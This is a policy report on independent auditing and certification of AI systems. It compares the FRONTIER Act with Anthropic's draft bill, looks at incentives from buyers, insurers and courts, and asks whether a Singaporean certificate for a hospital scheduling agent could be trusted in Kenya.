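| Who could halt a model | The Commerce Secretary, subject to review in court | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
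| Dangers that would justify halting it | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, some serious crimes by a model acting alone, and loss of control | Biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control |
| State rules on audits | Overridden | Overridden |

The difference between licensing and registering auditors could matter most for audit quality. A licensing authority can reject an applicant for poor methods or close ties to the industry, and the FRONTIER Act would require it to consider both.

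Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that, under the draft, the government could not block a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people. The same objection applies almost equally to the FRONTIER Act's suspension orders, which use the same figures. Anthropic wrote in June that states should keep their full authority unless there was a strong federal law. Its draft would override some state laws, including some in California, so by Anthropic's own standard the draft needs to be strong.

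### Customers who insist

Customers can ask for an audit without a new law. Desai advises executives who are choosing an AI supplier to find out who assessed it, whether the assessors had the right expertise, which safeguards they examined and what they left out. The hospital could put these questions to the maker of its scheduler and buy from someone else if the answers were poor. It would have little influence over the developer of the underlying model, which would lose very little business if one hospital left. A health ministry that bought for 200 hospitals would have more influence.

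Governments have used their buying power to get companies to submit to cybersecurity audits. American federal agencies generally buy cloud services through a programme called FedRAMP, in which independent assessors test the provider's security. A provider that refuses the test can still sell to everyone else, but it gives up a very large customer.

The US Defense Department's experience shows why a buyer might want more than a supplier's word. For years, the department let contractors declare for themselves that they protected sensitive information properly. In 2019, its inspector general reported that contractors were not consistently protecting it. The department has since been phasing in a requirement that many of them get a certificate from an outside assessor.

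This is good evidence that purchasing rules can create demand for audits, but it comes from a field with detailed, long-established requirements. A ministry that demanded "an independent AI audit" today might receive reports it couldn't compare. It would do better to specify the questions the audit must answer, such as whether the auditor saw models used only by staff and whether the developer could veto any findings. The FRONTIER Act would leave states' purchasing rules alone, so California could still ask for more in its contracts than federal law required.

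### Insurers and courts

Insurers can encourage audits by charging audited companies less or by refusing to cover companies that haven't been audited. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. A business whose policy has such a clause must bear the risk itself or buy separate cover from an insurer that may want to inspect the business's systems first. AIUC, the start-up that certifies and insures agents, depends on demand for this kind of cover.

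A discount by itself would rarely pay for a thorough audit. Brundage and colleagues estimate that even the most limited audit of a frontier developer would cost at least $300,000. With a 10% discount, the developer's annual premium would have to be $3 million for it to break even. Refusing cover is a stronger incentive for a small company whose customers expect it to be insured, like the maker of the scheduler, but a very large developer may be able to do without insurance.

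Cyber Essentials, a British certificate for basic computer security, is a somewhat encouraging precedent. The government has required it for certain public contracts since 2014, and smaller organisations that hold it can get free insurance. According to the government, organisations with the controls it requires make 92% fewer insurance claims. This may be partly because careful organisations are more likely to apply. The basic certificate also relies on self-assessment, so the figure is weak evidence for the value of an audit. Specialist insurance for AI is too new to provide comparable data.

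Courts could reward audits too. When a claimant has to show that a company was careless, a thorough audit whose recommendations the company followed would help its defence. But an audit can also help the claimant. If the auditor warned that the scheduler sometimes overwrote bookings and the maker did nothing, the patient's lawyer could use the report as strong evidence of carelessness. Some companies may avoid audits for this reason.

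The EU's new product liability rules give companies less reason to avoid learning about defects in their products. The rules cover software put on the market after 9 December 2026 and don't require an injured person to prove that the maker was careless. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and if the maker refuses, the court will presume that the product was defective. The rules protect only individuals, so an injured patient could use them but a hospital could not.

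Lawmakers can also offer companies a legal defence in return for good practice. Ohio did this in 2018 for businesses that follow a recognised cybersecurity standard and then suffer a data breach. A similar defence for audited AI companies would give them a strong reason to hire an auditor, but also a reason to look for the most lenient one. It would be safer to offer the defence only once somebody is inspecting the auditors' work.

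A voluntary promise can still have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission can act against American companies that deceive the public, and a company that advertised an independent audit it never had would be an obvious target. The accord's vague wording makes such a case hard to prove. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the commission, is also a vice chair of the task force that agreed on the December dates with the companies. He would therefore have to decide whether to act against a company for breaking a promise he had helped to arrange.

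### Should audits be compulsory?

Opponents of compulsory audits worry about cost and delay. In the newsletter *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, the commentator Amuse on X imagines a country where only three firms may inspect bridges and every appointment takes nine months. Such a shortage of inspectors could keep new companies out as effectively as a ban. Desai, who supports audits, also warns against a process too expensive for smaller developers.

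The FRONTIER Act deals with much of this through its size limits. The smallest developer subject to the yearly audit would be spending about $330 million a year on AI, so a $1 million audit would add 0.3%. The duty to hire a licensed verifier would not begin until a year after the government had licensed one with room for a client, and the Government Accountability Office would report on the market every year. That still might not be enough, because a single verifier with room for one client could start that one-year period for every large company.

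Size limits can also leave out companies that should be audited. If better methods let a small company train a dangerous model with less money and computing power, it might fall below the bill's thresholds and escape the audit. The Commerce Department could raise those thresholds, but only Congress could lower them.

Another objection is that nobody yet knows how to audit a frontier developer well, so a law might give weak methods official approval. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification, replies that the FRONTIER Act prescribes no single method. Verifiers would compete to improve their methods, and one whose work failed in practice could lose its licence. But the failure that reveals a verifier's poor methods could be a catastrophe. Fathom itself wants the government to have more power to make companies fix problems before disaster is imminent. Representative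 Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, doubts that private audits are enough and wants mandatory government reviews of the most advanced models.

Any routine inspection risks becoming a box-ticking exercise. A developer could learn which documents satisfy the auditor and produce them every year without changing how its engineers work. Unannounced visits, tests chosen by the auditor, and occasional checks of the auditor's own evidence would help. Voluntary audits carry the same risk, and the company can also stop inviting an auditor who looks too closely.

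The case against relying on promises is that a company is most likely to break one when keeping it would be expensive. David Robinson, who helped lead OpenAI's safety team until he resigned this autumn, told AP that the accord is "no substitute for hard law". He pointed out that new generations of models now arrive within weeks of each other. In May, Hatheway (2026) similarly argued in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that a government review without consequences is not meaningful oversight.

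Promises can bring in auditors sooner than a law can, so they are useful while a law is on its way, but the law is still needed. The accord gives companies three months to hire an auditor. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act in the first week of January, developers would have until January 2028 to hire one for the compliance audit. No law required METR's investigations at Anthropic and OpenAI, and evaluators have learned a good deal from them about what access they need.

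Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body that AI companies would fund and the US government would back, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before anyone could sell it in the United States. Startups and academic systems would be exempt. The heads of Microsoft and OpenAI endorsed the idea, and by September Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing such a body, Rubio-Licht reports.

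Companies have a practical reason to want predictable rules. In June, the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for almost three weeks, according to CNA. A developer that has seen this happen to a competitor may prefer a scheduled test with known criteria to the risk of a similar suspension.

Hassabis modelled his plan on FINRA, the private body that polices American stockbrokers. American law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, but his plan would make tests compulsory only once someone decides the methods are good enough. Companies that fund the standards body could keep finding reasons to wait. Congress could prevent that by setting a date now for compulsory access, penalties and the publication of findings, and leaving the choice of tests to a body that can revise them every few months.

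## Can a certificate from one country be trusted in another?

For most goods, a certificate from one country can be trusted in another. A British supermarket can accept a pesticide test from a Nairobi laboratory it has never visited, because other bodies have checked the laboratory. AI companies are starting to get certificates under the same system. These certificates cover how a company is run, but a foreign buyer mostly needs to know how the product will behave in the buyer's language and setting.

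### How recognition works for other goods

Suppose the Nairobi laboratory tests a shipment of green beans. Kenya's accreditation body, KENAS, examines the laboratory's methods and staff. Evaluators from other countries' accreditation bodies examine KENAS against ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for such bodies. If KENAS passes for this kind of testing, it can sign a recognition arrangement. The other signatories then treat results from laboratories KENAS accredits as equal to results from laboratories they accredit themselves, a principle UKAS calls "accredited once, accepted everywhere". The supermarket therefore doesn't have to repeat the test.

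Until the end of 2025, ILAC ran the global arrangement for laboratories and inspection bodies, and IAF ran the one for certifiers. On 1 January 2026, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI) replaced both. It has one arrangement and has kept the regional bodies that help to organise the evaluations, including AFRAC in Africa and APAC in Asia and the Pacific, according to Global ACI's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated launch unifies international accreditation organisations* (2026). Most former ILAC and IAF members had moved to Global ACI by mid-April. In Germany, the decision to move rests with the economics ministry, according to the national accreditation body, DAkkS.

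A regulator doesn't have to accept a foreign certificate because the issuing country's accreditation body has signed a recognition arrangement. DAkkS points out that recognition takes effect only where a law or a contract refers to the arrangement. Governments can copy a model clause from Global ACI's *Specifying the Use of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Accreditation* (2026). A government that uses the clause accepts certificates from any certifier that a signatory has accredited, but only "for the relevant standard and scope", which is the critical condition for AI certificates.

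### Does the arrangement cover AI?

IAF's *MLA Member List* (2025) describes two levels of recognition under the IAF arrangement, which Global ACI has taken over. A main scope covers a whole type of work, such as certifying management systems. Certificates under it are "equally reliable" because the certifiers follow the same rules. A sub-scope covers one standard, and certificates under it are "equivalent" because the certified organisations also meet the same requirements. KENAS has a sub-scope for ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, according to IAF's *GA Resolutions*.

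In Asia and the Pacific, the regional arrangement recognised AI management systems as of September 2025 (APAC, 2026). Global recognition is doubtful. In October 2025, IAF reported that its regional groups had added scopes over the past year, including information security in Africa and anti-bribery systems in Asia, but it did not mention AI. Under Global ACI's *Approved Resolutions Second General Assembly* (2025), existing signatories kept only the scopes that IAF and ILAC had published by the end of that year. Global ACI can add AI later, so a regulator should check the current list before relying on the model clause.

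National accreditation bodies have gone ahead anyway. Singapore's SAC opened a programme for certifiers in February 2025 (*Launch of ISO IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme*). After a pilot, Britain's UKAS accredited its first AI certifier, BSI. India's NABCB uses its own form, the *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), but takes the requirements from ISO/IEC 42006. One requirement bars certifiers from advising their ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. A foreign regulator can therefore expect the same rule in India as in Singapore.

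BSI now has British, Dutch and American accreditation for this AI standard. If customers everywhere accepted one accreditation, BSI would have less reason to pay for the other two, though it may just find all three useful for marketing.

The AI Quality Infrastructure (AIQI) Consortium wants to reduce such duplication. UKAS formed it with the City of London and the TIC Council, which represents testing and certification companies. Its members include accreditation bodies, certifiers, standards organisations and research institutes. Smith, who chairs it, says the consortium promotes ISO/IEC 42001, supports mutual recognition of AI certificates, and is working on common approaches to testing and a skills framework for assessors. These are mostly aims so far. The consortium can't make a regulator accept a certificate, and the certifiers among its members would gain from wider demand for certificates.

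### From Singapore to Nairobi

Suppose a company in Singapore makes the hospital scheduler, and a hospital in Nairobi wants to buy it. The company sends Kenya's health regulator an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a report from a Singaporean laboratory. The laboratory ran the scheduler on 300 referrals written in English and never saw it change the wrong patient's booking.

The certificate is easier to accept because SAC is a full member of Global ACI and ISO/IEC 42001 has the same requirements in both countries. If Kenyan rules contained the model clause and the global arrangement covered AI, the regulator could rely on the certificate without visiting the company. But the certificate would not include the scheduler's error rate.

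The laboratory report gives an error rate, but the regulator can't easily compare it with anyone else's. An accreditation body can confirm that the laboratory is competent, but two competent laboratories may still test different things. For example, one might count the scheduler's refusal to book as a failure, and the other might not. ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* finds that the vocabularies of the main standards organisations only partly overlap, and that laboratories' procedures for deeper safety tests are rarely compatible.

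Language is another problem. Say 40% of the Nairobi hospital's referrals are wholly or partly in Kiswahili. Suppose the scheduler gets 10% of those wrong and 1% of the English ones, which is about the highest error rate consistent with 300 clean runs. Its overall error rate in Nairobi would be 4.6%, although the laboratory's result would still be correct for English. Dias reports in *Closing the AI Assurance Divide* that government institutes tested models in ten languages in 2025, found weaker safeguards outside English, and concluded that automatic translation of the data was not good enough.

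The hospital may also use the scheduler in conditions the laboratory never considered. For instance, a tester in Singapore might assume that each patient has their own phone, and so miss the risk that a message confirming an appointment at an HIV clinic could reveal a patient's diagnosis to a relative who shares the phone.

The regulator would need evidence to investigate any of this, but the laboratory probably owes its client confidentiality. Privacy law can also prevent disclosure. If the underlying model comes from an American developer, US law forbids the company to give people's communications to a foreign authority, even anonymised, unless a suitable treaty or agreement is in place. To comply with Kenyan law, AICE Africa, a research organisation in Kenya, had to leave data on local devices and use blockchain cryptography when assessing AI safety. Dias thinks anonymising the data could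 have protected privacy equally well at a fraction of the cost.

If a clerk in Nairobi finds that the scheduler has overwritten a booking, she can complain to the company, then to its certifier and finally to SAC, which can review how the certifier handled the complaint. The certifier can suspend the certificate, but it can't compensate the patient or switch off the agent. Kenya's regulator may be able to ban the scheduler from Kenyan hospitals, but only if somebody reports the problem. The regulator could make approval conditional on a complaints address in Kenya and a duty to send it serious complaints within a few days.

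Both documents may also be out of date by the time the regulator decides. ITU notes that models now change weekly, so the model inside the scheduler might change 20 times during a five-month review.

### What it costs to check AI locally

Kenya could avoid some of these problems by testing the scheduler itself. In her February 2026 Partnership on AI report, Dias explains why few developing countries can do so yet. She draws on existing research, consultations and interviews with 20 practitioners in Asia, Latin America and Africa.

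Dias sets out five tasks for these countries:

- decide what needs checking, starting with a national assessment of AI risks
- choose how to check it, for example by testing products or by reviewing how companies work
- build the capacity to do so, including skills, computing power, data and funding
- set criteria through laws, guidance or technical standards
- cooperate with other countries.

A country that starts with a foreign test may measure the wrong thing. One widely used test of bias covers race, religion and gender but not caste, which matters a great deal in India. Before they could start testing, Indian evaluators had to adapt it. They went through the questions by hand, had people judge whether they made sense in India and translated them into seven languages. They then had human translators check the translations and devised new ways to score the answers.

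Building capacity costs the most. HELM, a broad set of tests from Stanford University, took about 19,500 hours of processing on GPUs, the specialised chips that run AI models. Eight GPUs running nonstop would need more than three months. The researchers also spent $38,001 on access to closed models. HELM compared 30 models in 42 situations, so a regulator checking one scheduler would need much less. But Google's cloud service charges from about $500 a month to rent the least powerful chips to $64,000 for the most powerful. Only 33 countries have data centres that can train or run AI, and in 2024, 38% of Africans had a stable internet connection.

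Finding people may be even harder. One interviewee said that certification bodies in many developing countries lack the staff and money to take on AI, and that skilled workers often leave for better pay abroad. India's first allocation for AI trust and safety was about $2 million, and Brazil's was about $7 million. In 2025 the American testing institute received $82 million and the British one $65 million. The comparison is rough because these organisations don't all do the same work. At the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate, India's $2 million would buy three to six of the most limited audits of a frontier developer.

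Most of the interviewees work in assurance, so they would naturally want more of it. But some of what they told Dias suggests that the market will grow slowly. One said that the companies using assurance in developing countries are mainly those with international clients, which use it because of foreign rules such as the EU's AI Act. Many governments have more urgent things to pay for, such as relieving hunger.

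Dias therefore recommends starting with critical uses, such as health care and education, and with reviews of how organisations work, which need little computing power. Free testing software can also save money. A UN fund for AI, now in preparation, could help if it pays for assurance as well as for building AI.

### National, regional or foreign?

Kenya could train its own auditors, share a centre with its neighbours or rely on certificates from abroad.

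| | National auditors | Regional centre | Foreign certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local knowledge | Best, including of Kenyan law and health care | Good for shared languages and common uses | Often poor |
| Cost to Kenya | Highest, since it pays for all the staff and computing | Moderate, since members share the bill | Lowest, since the seller pays |
| Access to evidence | Can demand it in Kenya, but may struggle with foreign developers | More bargaining power if members act together | Depends on the foreign certifier |
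| Complaints | Can investigate on the spot | Needs an office or partner in each country | Go abroad |
| Main weakness | Too few experts, who may leave | Members may disagree or stop paying | Kenya can't tell what the certifier missed |

Relying on foreign assessments can be reasonable, and many medicines regulators do it to save time. But a drug acts in much the same way in Singapore and Nairobi, while an agent may behave very differently when its users speak a different language.

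For the scheduler, it makes most sense to combine the foreign certificate with regional testing. Kenya could accept the certificate as evidence of how the company is managed and spend its own money on what the certificate doesn't cover. A regional centre could write 300 realistic referrals in Kiswahili and use them to test every scheduler on sale in Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda. If the centre cost $3 million a year and six countries split the bill equally, each would pay $500,000 a year. Kenya would still need a few of its own specialists to investigate complaints and decide whether the test results were good enough.

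Africa already has some of the necessary institutions. The African Accreditation Cooperation (AFRAC) organises evaluations of accreditation bodies, and the Kenya Accreditation Service (KENAS) could build on its experience with information security to accredit AI certifiers. Laws that keep data inside a country could prevent a regional centre from using real patients' records. Invented referrals would avoid this problem, but doctors would have to check that they were realistic.

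Southeast Asia is further ahead with regional testing. AI Singapore has built SEA-HELM, a set of tests covering several of the region's languages, and Singapore's government has run a red-teaming challenge focused on the Asia-Pacific. But Singapore already had money and expertise, while an African centre might need a wealthier partner or outside funding.

### How countries rate on recognition

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) is one of the few attempts to compare countries on this point. The conference's AI committee published it in November. Zeng Yi (Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance) and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (University of Cambridge) led the work. Most of the writers came from Chinese institutions, and the contributors included Huawei, Tencent and BSI.

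The researchers looked at 24 countries and gave each a tier, from S at the top to D at the bottom, on each of 22 indicators. One indicator covers mutual recognition of certificates, disputes and enforcement across borders:

| Tier | What a country needs |
|---|---|
| S | All of the following: a signed IAF or ILAC arrangement, an agreement with another country on regulating AI, a route for cross-border complaints, joint investigations or similar cooperation, a ruling on a foreign AI provider, and checks on AI services from abroad |
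| A | Joint investigations or similar cooperation and a ruling on a foreign provider, plus either a complaints route or checks on foreign services |
| B | Either the cooperation or the ruling |
| C | Either a complaints route or checks on foreign services |
| D | None of the requirements for tier C or above |

Fewer than 30% of the countries, or seven at most, reached S or A. The World Internet Conference publishes no overall scores or ranking. The only African countries it assessed were Egypt, Ethiopia and South Africa, so Kenya is not in the sample.

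The low share is poor evidence about certificates, because the criteria mostly measure enforcement. Only tier S requires a signed recognition arrangement, and the arrangement need not cover AI. A country that had signed one and agreed to cooperate with foreign regulators, but had done nothing else on the list, would get a D. A country with no recognition arrangement could get an A by investigating and penalising foreign companies, and this enforcement might well be more useful to the clerk in Nairobi than a signed arrangement.

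The researchers used only public information and counted an arrangement as absent if they couldn't find it, so secretive governments may look worse than they are. China is among the 24 countries, so a mostly Chinese team was also assessing its own government. Others can at least repeat the work, because the criteria are published.

The World Internet Conference recommends that countries first exchange methods and test models together, and only then gradually explore recognising one another's results. That order would suit Kenya, because its regulator can't safely accept a Singaporean score until it understands how the laboratory got it.

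### Common standards and local fit

Smith argues that purely national approaches would leave companies with incompatible rules, while a common system would give smaller countries access to shared expertise. He has a point about small markets, because if every country required a different audit, the scheduler's maker might decide that Kenya wasn't worth the trouble.

Dias worries that highly technical standards can leave out local concerns and that demanding professional requirements can drive assessors in poorer countries out of business. Those countries have also had little say in AI governance. In 2024, a UN survey of seven major AI governance efforts outside the UN found that 118 countries had taken part in none of them. Partnership on AI's *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem* supports international standards but recommends that governments help people from developing countries take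 part in writing them.

Some of the practitioners Dias interviewed want international standards to focus on assessors' expertise and openness, and to leave out specific test methods and pass marks. This would let Kenya decide how many wrong bookings to tolerate. But if every laboratory also chose its own method, nobody could compare the results.

It would be better to standardise how laboratories count and report failures, and let each country choose the test cases and the pass mark. All laboratories could define a wrong booking the same way, describe the referrals they used and give an upper bound on the failure rate. Kenya might then accept the Singaporean result for English and ask only for a second test in Kiswahili. Something similar has happened on a small scale in Singapore's testing pilot, where Asenion, an assurance company based in Canada and Sweden, worked with a Taiwanese maker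 of recruitment software to adapt international tests to requirements in Southeast Asia.

### The United States and China

Certificates for ordinary goods pass easily between the United States and China, whose accreditation bodies both signed the old IAF and ILAC arrangements. Cooperation on testing AI is much narrower. The network of government institutes that runs joint tests includes the United States and Kenya but not China. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, so Kenya may eventually receive guidance on good testing practice from two rival groups.

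Rivalry between the United States and China makes test results hardest to compare when the tests are sensitive. To compare results on hacking or biological weapons, institutes have to show one another their test tasks and explain how a model failed. Either government could fear that the other would use the tasks to improve its own models, or use the failures to attack its rival's systems. These concerns don't apply to a test of hospital bookings in Kiswahili, which both American and Chinese laboratories could run.

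The hospital in Nairobi may have to choose between a scheduler built on an American model and a cheaper one built on a Chinese open-weight model. If each has results only from its own country's tests, the regulator can't tell which makes fewer mistakes. It could require the same test for both, but a small country may hesitate to impose rules on powerful foreign companies. The EU's AI Act has already provoked threats of tariffs, and Dias points out that most developing countries, especially those that depend on aid, have less power to resist such pressure. Such threats would be less effective if Kenya and its neighbours adopted the requirement together.
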